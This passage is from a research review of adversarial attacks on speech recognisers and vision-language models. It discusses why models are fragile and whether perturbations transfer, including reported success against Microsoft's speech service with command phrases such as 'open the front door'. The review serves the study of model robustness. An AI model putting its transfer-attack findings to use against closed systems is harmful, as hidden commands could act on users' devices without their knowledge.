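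Scoring an attack on a vision language model is harder than scoring one on a classifier because two different sentences can correctly describe the same picture. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a common solution. After a gradient attack on four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each model described the altered image in one sentence, and a language model judged whether the attack had worked. The success rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the attack.

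Commercial models are also vulnerable. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that an earlier method for making them produce a chosen caption succeeded in 34 to 66% of attempts, depending on the test. The attackers did not have these models' weights, so they had to develop the perturbations on other models.

### Comparing images with speech

Robust accuracy in vision and WER in speech are not directly comparable, because a transcript can be partly right, while a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Whisper large still got about two thirds of the words right under attack at 40 dB, but it would have scored much lower if only perfect sentences counted. The longer output also makes targeted attacks harder, because the attacker has to make the model output every word of the target sentence.

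Image classifiers and speech recognition models take inputs of similar size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common format for ImageNet classifiers, contains about 150,000 numbers, compared with 160,000 samples in ten seconds of speech. But an attacker receives an image all at once, while speech arrives over time, so Xie and colleagues had to guess the coming words. An attacker can also put a sound before the speech that stops Whisper from transcribing it.

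The usual limits on noise are looser for images than for speech. In an image with a root mean square pixel value of 0.5, noise at the 8/255 limit in every pixel has an SNR of about 24 dB, and at 4/255 about 30 dB. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper at 35 and 40 dB. The scores are therefore not directly comparable, because the attacks weren't equally strong. The image noise is not necessarily easier to notice, though, since eyes and ears respond differently.

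Speech also lacks an equivalent of RobustBench's shared perturbation limits and attacks. Most studies choose their own recordings, limits and attacks. Shah and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to a common standard, but its only tailored attack is PGD, so it probably overstated the robustness of Wav2Vec2. RobustBench combines several attacks to reduce the risk of such overestimates.

Speech researchers have reproduced the central 2013 finding about image classifiers. Noise computed against an accurate model does much more damage than random noise of the same strength, and an attacker who has the model's weights can usually choose the output. Universal perturbations work in both fields. *VisInject* distinguishes between disturbing a model and controlling it, and this distinction applies to speech too, since spoiling Whisper's transcripts took much less noise than making it write a chosen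 sentence.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Su and colleagues reported in image classifiers has not appeared in speech recognition. Shah and colleagues found that more accurate recognisers lost slightly less accuracy under attack, and larger Whisper models made fewer errors than smaller ones. Model design does affect robustness in both fields. Targeted attacks needed much louder noise to fool recurrent recognisers than Transformers, even when the models had similar error rates on clean audio.

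Unlike the vision results on defended models, the attacks on Whisper, Canary and Wav2Vec2 tested models whose developers had not adversarially trained them. They show how ordinary recognisers fail, but not whether speech recognition has a ceiling on robustness like the one Bartoldson and colleagues predict, or whether noise strong enough to fool a defended recogniser would also change what people hear. In Schönherr and colleagues' listening test, noise that fooled an undefended recogniser did not change what people heard.

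## Why does low ordinary error not protect a model?

Ordinary error is an average over the recordings people normally make, but an attacker needs to find only one error among all the recordings that a listener couldn't tell apart from the original. Researchers have mostly studied the causes of these nearby errors in image classifiers, which are easier to retrain than speech recognisers. Some of their arguments are purely geometric and apply to any model, but others depend on what a model has learned and must be tested separately on speech recognisers.

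### The distance to the nearest error

A recording of n samples is a point in n-dimensional space, and adding noise moves the point by a distance equal to the noise's L2 norm. A model's error set is the set of all inputs it gets wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the chance of random noise moving a clean input into this set is closely linked to the distance from the clean input to the nearest point in the set.

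Suppose the boundary of the error set is flat, like a wall, at a distance d from the recording. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ in each sample pushes the recording in a random direction, but only movement toward the wall can cause an error. Movement in any single direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The probability μ of crossing the wall is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

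d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each sample causes an error 1% of the time. If the decision boundary is flat, it is 2.33σ from the original recording. The noise has a length of about σ√n, where n is the number of samples, because it also moves the recording in directions parallel to the boundary. This makes little difference in three dimensions, but ten seconds of audio has 160,000 samples, so the noise has a length of about 400σ. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 172 times as far from the original as the nearest error. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can cause an error with noise about 45 dB quieter than the random noise.

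| Share of noisy copies that cause an error | Distance to the nearest error | Attacker's noise, relative to the random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 44.7 dB quieter |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 40.6 dB quieter |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75σ | 38.5 dB quieter |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00σ | 36.5 dB quieter |

Errors become ten million times rarer from the top row to the bottom, but the attacker needs to add only about 8 dB more noise. These figures are illustrative, because a recogniser chooses among countless transcripts and its decision boundaries may not be flat.

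Ford and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line, so the errors were about as near as they would be if the boundary were flat. The model furthest from the line was adversarially trained, and its errors were further away than predicted.

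The formula can also overstate the distance to the nearest error when it covers only one kind of error. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD searched for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related bound without assuming a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise around an input causes errors with a probability μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies are within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary puts errors as far away as the theorem allows. The theorem applies to speech recognisers if "error" means any wrong transcript. For example, if white noise 20 dB below the speech spoils the transcript of 1% of the noisy copies of a ten-second recording, a further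 change about 65 dB below the speech is enough to cause a wrong transcript in at least half of the copies. However, the theorem covers recordings that already contain noise, and the error could be one unimportant word.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved that for clean inputs as well, the error rate alone sets an upper limit on the average distance from an input to the nearest error, whatever the model. Their proof is for a simple artificial dataset. Such proofs require an exact description of the data, which nobody has for speech.

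If errors on noisy inputs imply adversarial errors nearby, training on noisy inputs should help. Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had found almost none. The size of the noise may explain the difference, since the formula implies that pushing errors out to a given distance requires training noise much longer than that distance. Goodfellow and colleagues used noise of the same size as the attack, while Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise up to about 22 units long and searched for errors within 1 unit. But errors on noisy inputs are themselves hard to remove. One of Ford and colleagues' networks classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new noisy images.

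### Small changes that add up

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation δ changes its score by w · δ. An attacker who may change each value by ε adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. With n values and weights of average size m, the score then moves by

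ε · m · n.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about ε · m · √n if the weights are all equally large. For ten seconds of audio, the attacker's noise therefore has 400 times the effect of equally loud random noise.

Designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks are not linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues give LSTMs as an example. To support their account, they showed that a linear classifier can be just as fragile as a deep network. Their classifier for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25.

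But linearity and many dimensions are not enough on their own to make a model vulnerable. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), a review of the proposed explanations, notes that linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that the number of dimensions is irrelevant, and that the problem arises when the boundary lies close to the data. In two dimensions, for example, a vertical line through the origin separates a class at (1, 0) from a class at (−1, 0), and each class is at a distance of 1 from the line. If the line is tilted by 89 degrees, it still separates them perfectly, but the distance falls to 0.017. Both lines have zero clean error, so clean error cannot be used to tell which is safer.

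In speech recognition, near-linear behaviour may explain why transcripts are easy to spoil, but it doesn't explain why targeted attacks succeed, since Carlini and Wagner's single-step attack could not produce a chosen sentence. It also doesn't explain why Olivier and Raj found it harder to make LSTMs produce a target transcript than Transformers.

### Useful patterns that people ignore

Training may leave the decision boundary so close to the data because models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Ordinary training rewards any pattern that lowers the loss, whether it is the shape of an ear in an image or a faint texture.

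Their definition covers a two-way choice with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any number computed from the input, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if

the average of y · f(x) is above zero,

and robustly useful if

the average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is also above zero.

A fragile, or "non-robust", feature is useful on clean inputs, but a small perturbation can reverse its connection to the label.

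Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a classifier can learn anything from fragile features alone. They gave each training image a new target label, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label, and recorded the target as the correct answer. An image that a person would still see as a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels. They drew the targets at random in one version and gave every class a fixed wrong target in another, so that whatever a person could see in an image from the second version pointed to the wrong answer.

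| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks had apparently learned something about real cats from dogs with cat-like perturbations.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build images that kept only the features it relied on. A new network trained normally on these images was accurate and also fairly robust. This makes vulnerability partly a property of the data and suggests that more data with the same fragile patterns would not remove it.

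Among the published replies, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. This objection is weaker for the version with fixed wrong targets, where robust features in the original images point to the wrong class. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unperturbed images with entirely wrong labels, and it still generalised to correctly labelled test images. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from errors. Good accuracy after training on wrong labels is therefore weaker evidence for hidden features than it first appears.

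In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network while ten others trained on the same task still classified the image correctly. The perturbations fooled the targeted network 98.6% of the time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about the true classes. He repeated the experiment with each class paired with a fixed wrong label, and measured how often the new network gave a clean image its true label and how often it gave the paired wrong label.

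| Perturbations (L-infinity limit of 8/255) | True label | Paired wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Even with ordinary PGD, the network more often used the visible content and predicted the wrong label than used the hidden patterns and predicted the true one. Under an L2 limit, it used the hidden patterns slightly more often than the visible content (33.2% versus 27.3%). The fragile features are real, but how much a network learns from them depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation.

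Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images are nearly all black or nearly all white, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When he trained a deep network until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust when he stopped training early. Training transcripts for speech also contain mistakes, and memorising those mistakes could conceivably have a similar effect.

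Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. This defence is fair because their conclusion requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns. Researchers continue to propose other explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

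### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

If fragile features help a model on clean inputs, a model that stops using them should become less accurate on those inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

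With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label reverses the sign of that mean, and a classifier that relies on the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

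A better classifier cannot avoid this problem. To exceed 95% accuracy, it must rely on the weak features when the strong one points to the wrong class. But an attacked input whose strong feature points to the right class looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature points to the wrong one, so a classifier that labels the unaltered input correctly must mislabel the attacked one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − e, robust accuracy is at most 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

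A similar pattern appeared in real images. Adversarial training could improve accuracy on clean images when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but it reduced clean accuracy when the full training sets were used.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images do not resemble this task. They measured the largest pixel difference between each training image and its nearest neighbour with another label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest difference was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. For handwritten digits it was 0.737, against a limit of 0.1. Two other datasets were also well separated once the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

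When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also withstand every perturbation smaller than r. One such classifier picks the class closest to the input. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but building it requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies, which ordinary training doesn't provide. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% accuracy on clean images and 0% under the PGD attack, while adversarial training gave 83.51% and 43.51%. The adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images, so much of the failure lay in generalising to new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches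 off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On a collection of house numbers, it raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since dropout improved both figures, the method without it was falling short of what was possible. Yang and colleagues blame such shortcomings in training methods for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The trade-off remains common in practice, but the evidence that it is unavoidable is weak.

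### Which explanation fits speech?

More varied training data made Whisper far better than the SpeechBrain model under white noise, but hardly any better under adversarial noise. This fits poorly with the flat-boundary formula, by which a recogniser that tolerates louder random noise at the same error rate should also have its nearest error further away by the same factor. Among the Whisper models, the larger ones made fewer errors under both kinds of noise, as the formula would suggest. The geometry explains how a model can tolerate loud random noise and still have errors very close by, but resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance to adversarial noise when two models were trained on different data. White noise as strong as the speech also causes errors in far more than 1% of transcripts, so the comparison lies outside the range that Ford and colleagues tested.

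Fragile features fit the comparison better. A recogniser trained on varied recordings is less likely to rely on cues that a poor microphone or a noisy street would destroy, but it may still use cues that survive ordinary noise and that an attacker can reverse. Lebryk and colleagues found that several models filled in numbers the researchers had silenced, which gives some reason to think recognisers use cues that people ignore. The finding doesn't show that a small perturbation could reverse those cues.

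The relabelled-data experiment would be a more direct test. A researcher would perturb recordings so that one recogniser transcribes them as other sentences, train a new recogniser on these recordings and their false transcripts, and see whether it could transcribe ordinary speech. Some attacks would probably fail this test. Raina and colleagues' muting sounds never silenced a Whisper model of a different size in their pairwise tests, so these sounds look more like Nakkiran's bugs than features that many models share.

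*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a related trade-off in which discouraging a model from using shortcuts makes it more reliable in new environments but less accurate in familiar ones. Whisper is reliable in new environments but not under attack, so an explanation for reliability in new environments does not necessarily explain reliability under attack.

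Other recent work on speech addresses the causes only indirectly. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) examines which speech sounds DeepSpeech confuses under targeted attacks, but does not explain why these errors occur so close to the original recording. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that recognisers respond mainly to the size of a perturbation and much less to the attack's objective. But it mainly concerns attacks on models that combine sound, images and text, and one of its objectives manipulates attention to the images. Prescott and colleagues' comparison with random noise shows that size is not the only thing that matters when the noise is computed against the recogniser itself.

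The set of recordings that produce any one chosen sentence also appears to be narrow. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to change the transcripts of ordinary recordings broke their quietest targeted perturbations. Making a perturbation survive such noise took about 10 dB more distortion. If the set had a single flat boundary, a recording just inside it would stay inside about half the time when noise was added. But the set for an exact sentence has boundaries on many sides, because a change to any word counts as a failure.

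More accurate recognisers have not proved more fragile, and the only trade-off Olivier and Raj found was that one defence raised Whisper's clean error. Yang and colleagues' argument for images may not fully apply to speech, though, because a very short sound can distinguish two words. Suppose two ten-second recordings are identical except that one contains the burst of a "k", which turns "lock" into "clock". If the burst lasts 50 milliseconds and has a fifth of the speech's average amplitude, the difference between the recordings is 37 dB quieter than the speech. Noise 40 dB quieter than the speech could move either recording to the midpoint, where the burst is half as loud. A recogniser can give only one transcript there, so it would be wrong for one of the two recordings. Some errors at that noise level may be unavoidable, but this could explain only an occasional consonant, whereas Whisper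 large got about a third of its words wrong.

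## Do attacks carry over to models the attacker cannot inspect?

Nearly all the successful attacks described so far used the gradients of the target model, which an attacker cannot compute for a closed service. Searching without gradients is slow, and Abdullah and colleagues say it takes hundreds of thousands of queries for a single recording. An attacker can instead compute the noise on a surrogate, a model they do have, and then try it on the target. If the noise also fools the target, it is said to transfer.

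Transfer therefore determines how much white-box results matter for closed systems. Keeping the weights secret gives little protection if noise transfers easily, but if it almost never transfers, the results apply mainly to models anybody can download. In vision, noise computed on other models has worked on commercial systems. For speech, two surveys written at about the same time reached opposite conclusions about transfer.

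### Two surveys, opposite answers

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have made it easy. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same LibriSpeech data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. They then trained nine more with the seed also held constant. Each copy had a WER of about 8%. The researchers picked 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly, and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to alter them so that they would be transcribed as 11 target phrases, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account".

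Abdullah and colleagues kept 17,243 perturbations, both quiet ones and louder ones that the surrogate transcribed with high confidence. None made another copy produce the target phrase, even when the two copies shared a seed. Nor did the phrase appear among another copy's ten most likely transcripts. A second test with PGD, using well over 200,000 perturbations, also produced no transfers. The researchers attribute this to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the calculations, which give even "identical" copies different decision boundaries.

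The 17,243 perturbations are not independent, because many are versions of the same attack saved at different steps. They cover only 98 × 11 = 1,078 pairs of recording and target. But if even one pair in 300 transferred, a test of this size would very probably have included at least one that did.

Noise sometimes transferred when the target transcript was almost the same as the original. For each recording, the researchers took the surrogate's second most likely transcript as the target, which might be "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Quiet perturbations then transferred 6.5% of the time and loud ones 40%. With the third most likely transcript, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that researchers should concentrate on other attacks. Several teams whose attacks they surveyed, including Qin's and Schönherr's, had told Abdullah's group that they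 had not tested transfer and expected it to fail.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disputed this. They also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, but combined it with a method designed to keep perturbations working through a loudspeaker, and limited the noise to frequencies of 200 to 4,000 Hz. They added the noise to two-second clips of songs and saved the result every ten steps, up to 150 times for each phrase. They then tested the versions that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 on later releases of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's speech service, through both its programming interface and its website.

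| Target phrase | Fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Of these, fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft, programming interface | Microsoft, website | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 | 90 | 4.9 to 12.2 dB |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 | 71 | 5.1 to 6.2 dB |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 5.3 to 8.5 dB |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 3.9 to 7.3 dB |
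| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 | 69 | 4.9 to 9.3 dB |

For "turn off the light", 87 of the 92 versions worked on Microsoft's programming interface. Chen and colleagues tried ten phrases, but the table covers only the five that transferred in full. Some of the others transferred in part, such as "connect bluetooth", which was transcribed as "bluetooth".

### How far do the conditions explain the conflict?

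Chen and colleagues used noise with 25 to 64% of the music's amplitude (a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 to 12 dB), which is too loud to count as a small perturbation by any of the thresholds used for speech. They also measured success generously, counting a perturbation if the phrase appeared anywhere among Microsoft's top five transcripts or DeepSpeech's top ten, though an ordinary user would see only the first.

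The counts also overstate the evidence. The versions of each phrase come from a single run of the attack on one clip, saved ten steps apart, so they closely resemble one another. The 87 successes for "turn off the light" are therefore closer to one success than to 87. A better measure is that the attack succeeded on five of the ten phrases.

But differences in loudness and scoring cannot explain the whole disagreement. Abdullah and colleagues let PGD change each sample by up to 5%. If that means 5% of the maximum amplitude, a perturbation that reached the limit in every sample would be as strong as speech with a root mean square amplitude of 0.05. Some of their perturbations may therefore have been as loud as Chen and colleagues' and still failed to transfer. Abdullah and colleagues also checked the ten most likely transcripts and did not find the target among them.

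The more important difference is probably how the two teams computed the perturbations. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops once it finds a perturbation that works on the surrogate, and that perturbation may depend on quirks of a single network. A perturbation that must still work after filtering and other distortion has to resemble the target more strongly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the perturbations in the earlier survey overfitted to DeepSpeech in this way.

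DeepSpeech can recognise "weather" from letters squeezed into about 120 milliseconds, faster than anybody could say the word. They also noticed that the letters came at closer to the pace of real speech in their one- and two-second clips than in their four-second clips. Two-second clips gave the best results, perhaps because another model is more likely to recognise a word that lasts about as long as a spoken one. They did not test this explanation separately.

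If it is right, the noise may transfer because it contains a rough imitation of the spoken command, which a listener might also make out. Chen and colleagues did not report a listening test for these clips. In a second experiment, they computed noise on Kaldi with code from an earlier attack called Devil's Whisper. This succeeded with two phrases against both Google's and Microsoft's services, but they give no success rate.

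The surveys' findings differ less than their conclusions do. Two of Chen and colleagues' five phrases never transferred to the next release of DeepSpeech, and two others transferred less than a fifth of the time. These results refute the claim that optimised noise cannot transfer between recognisers, but they do not show that quiet noise can transfer.

### Why chosen sentences rarely transfer

Some of the researchers behind the 2020 survey later investigated the cause of this limited transfer. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues first removed parts of DeepSpeech one at a time, but transfer stayed at 0%. So they built a much simpler recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for only the spoken numbers from one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings, computed 4,050 perturbations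 and tested each on the four copies it had not been computed on. Of these perturbations, 42% transferred.

They then changed one feature at a time and retrained all five copies.

| Version of the recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Images of handwritten numbers as input instead of speech | 19% |
| Hand-designed sound features replaced by learned ones | 60% |
| Recurrent layer replaced by a convolutional one | 88% |
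| One label for the whole clip instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| Vocabulary of 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

The last row largely explains why sentences are so hard to transfer. If each number transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer 0.42⁴ = 3.1% of the time, close to the 4% observed. At the same rate per word, a seven-word sentence would transfer about once in 430 attempts. Words in real speech are not independent, but an attacker who needs every word to be right faces the same problem. If the rate per word rose to 95%, a seven-word sentence would transfer 70% of the time.

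The image result needs more caution because the researchers flattened each picture into a single row of numbers, which separates neighboring pixels, and fed it to a network built for sound. In their tests with ordinary image models, transfer was close to 100%. They also put no limit on the size of the perturbations, so the percentages do not show how well quiet noise transfers.

Abdullah and colleagues predicted that real recognisers would remain resistant to transferred attacks, because the features that hinder transfer also make recognisers accurate. This argument is convincing for long outputs and large vocabularies, which any useful recogniser must have, but less so for recurrent layers and hand-designed sound features. Whisper and Wav2Vec2 are both more accurate than DeepSpeech, and both use Transformers instead of recurrent layers. Wav2Vec2 also learns its features directly from the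 waveform. Two of the features that hinder transfer were therefore already disappearing from accurate recognisers.

### Self-supervised models are the exception

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) further weakened the case that attacks do not transfer between models. It tested newer recognisers, concentrating on those with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns, for example, to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings.

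The researchers took 85 LibriSpeech recordings and gave each an unrelated target sentence of similar length. To keep the noise from fitting one network too closely, they computed it on Wav2Vec2 Large and HuBERT Large together by adding the two models' losses, and kept dropout on throughout the 10,000 steps to switch off random parts of both models. They also chose the version of the noise that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec Base, which they had not used to compute the gradients. The average SNR was 30 dB, at the quiet end of what a listener might notice.

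They then tried the same 85 files on other recognisers. Their targeted success rate is 1 minus the WER against the target sentence, with negative values set to zero. It measures roughly how much of the target sentence the model transcribed, not how often it transcribed the whole sentence. The last column is the WER against what the speaker said, capped at 100%.

| Recogniser (none used to compute the noise) | Unlabelled pretraining data | Clean WER | Targeted success | WER under attack |
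|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 1.8% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 1.9% | 66.0% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base | LibriSpeech | 2.6% | 55.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | LibriSpeech | 2.3% | 50.7% | 100% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | LibriSpeech | 3.5% | 50.4% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 2.9% | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Common Voice | 7.7% | 19.7% | 100% |
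| M-CTC Large | None | 21.7% | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 3.5% | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 2.9% | 5.9% | 86.4% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 2.3% | 6.5% | 90.6% |

Accuracy on clean speech explains little of this pattern. The SpeechBrain Transformer and the Wav2Vec2 Large model pretrained on LibriSpeech both have a clean WER of 2.3%, but targeted success was 6.5% on the first and 50.7% on the second. Targeted success was highest on HuBERT XLarge, the most accurate model in the table.

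A success rate of 50% still leaves a badly garbled sentence, which would rarely trigger a precise command. Success rate is also a much looser measure than the exact match that the 2020 survey required. But in that survey the targets didn't transfer at all. The rates of 6 to 8% on models without pretraining probably reflect little more than chance, because they fell to between 1 and 4% when the researchers made the noise louder, at 22 dB. On most of the pretrained models, louder noise raised the success rate, which reached 95.5% on HuBERT XLarge.

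The noise also caused many errors in models that did not produce the target. Speech2Text's WER rose from 3.5% to 63.3%, and the SpeechBrain Transformer's from 2.3% to 90.6%. An attacker who only wants to prevent a correct transcript can therefore use a surrogate that is much less similar to the secret model.

### Is pretraining really the cause?

Besides their training method, most of the pretrained models share nearly the same design and learned from the same audiobooks. To separate these influences, Olivier and colleagues compared Wav2Vec2 models pretrained on 60,000 hours of speech, on 960 hours and on none. This time they counted matching characters, which gives partial credit for misspelt words. Two unrelated sentences share 15 to 20% of their characters by this measure, so only rates above about 20% count as transfer.

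Noise computed on well-trained pretrained models scored roughly 25 to 47% on other pretrained models, but only about 7 to 11% on models trained from scratch. Noise computed on the models trained from scratch scored 2 to 3% on the pretrained ones.

The models trained from scratch were inaccurate, with WERs of 9.1% and 11.3%, which complicates the comparison. The researchers therefore included a pretrained model with a WER of 11.1%, which had learned to transcribe from just ten hours of labelled speech. Noise from the model pretrained on 60,000 hours scored 42.7% on this model, compared with 7.2% on the model trained from scratch with a WER of 11.3%. The two target models have the same design and similar accuracy, so neither factor can explain the difference. This is good evidence that pretraining makes transfer easier, at least within the Wav2Vec2 family.

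Pretraining alone doesn't make a model a good surrogate. Models tuned on only one or ten hours of labelled speech were poor surrogates for models with different pretraining. Dropout also mattered. In one plotted example, the noise fitted the surrogate faster without dropout but lost its effect on other models. The pretraining data matter too, since success was only about 20% on the Wav2Vec2 model pretrained on Common Voice, which the surrogates had not been pretrained on.

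Olivier and colleagues attribute transfer to overlap between the features two models learn. If both models rely on the same fragile features, like those Ilyas and colleagues found in images, the same perturbation should fool both. A precise target requires the attacker to control many features at once, and the attack fails if the second model doesn't use enough of them.

Two experiments support the point about precision. In one, the researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 image classifier, specifying first its most likely label, then its two most likely labels in order, and so on. As they specified more labels, transfer fell from above 30% to about 10%, no better than guessing, even though the attack still worked on the surrogate more than 95% of the time. In the other, they trained five small speech recognisers and tried an undemanding change, adding the word "But" to the start of an otherwise unaltered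 transcript. This transferred 18% of the time at 30 dB.

Pretraining may also help attacks transfer, by making models represent more of the same information. A recogniser trained only to transcribe can ignore much of the sound, because speech is redundant and listeners can follow it even with most frequencies removed. Two such recognisers may therefore rely on different cues. A model that has to predict hidden parts of the sound needs to represent nearly all of it, so two of these models should have more in common. This fits the results, but Olivier and colleagues call it a hypothesis and did not measure how much the models' representations overlap.

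The same study also found that improving transcription can make a recogniser easier to attack. Several of the recognisers used a separate language model to choose more plausible word sequences. Adding one to HuBERT XLarge lowered its clean WER from 2.0 to 1.8%, but raised targeted success from 63.9 to 80.9%. The targets were ordinary English sentences, so the language model corrected errors in the transcripts the attacker was trying to produce, as well as the recogniser's usual errors.

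### Secret models with public ancestors

Many organisations build a recogniser by fine-tuning an open model on their own recordings. Even if the new weights are secret, the attacker can download the original model. Olivier and colleagues tested four Wav2Vec2 Base models that shared the same pretraining but were fine-tuned on different amounts of labelled speech, from one hour to 960 hours. They computed noise on each model and tried it on the other three. Character-level success was between 53 and 88% in 11 of the 12 pairings, which is higher than for nearly all pairs of Wav2Vec2 models with separate pretraining.

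CommanderSong, an older attack that hides commands in music, transferred from Kaldi to the Chinese company iFlytek's recogniser but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek had tuned its system from the same pretrained Kaldi model. If so, the attack transferred because the two systems shared an origin, and iFlytek's was less of a black box than it appeared. Keeping the weights secret may therefore not protect a system fine-tuned from a public model.

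### Transfer to and from Whisper

Whisper was trained on labelled recordings, without self-supervised pretraining, so the findings for Wav2Vec2 may not apply to it. Some evidence suggests that Whisper is hard to attack without access to the model. In pairwise tests, the muting sounds that Raina and colleagues made for one Whisper model never silenced a model of another size, and the noise that Xie and colleagues made for other recognisers barely affected Whisper small.

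Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, found that attacks transferred more when they aimed for any wrong transcript rather than a chosen one. They tested the tiny and base versions of Whisper and three sizes of Speech2Text, using each in turn as surrogate and victim. They ran every attack for 50 steps on the first 500 recordings in LibriSpeech test-clean and on 500 from another collection.

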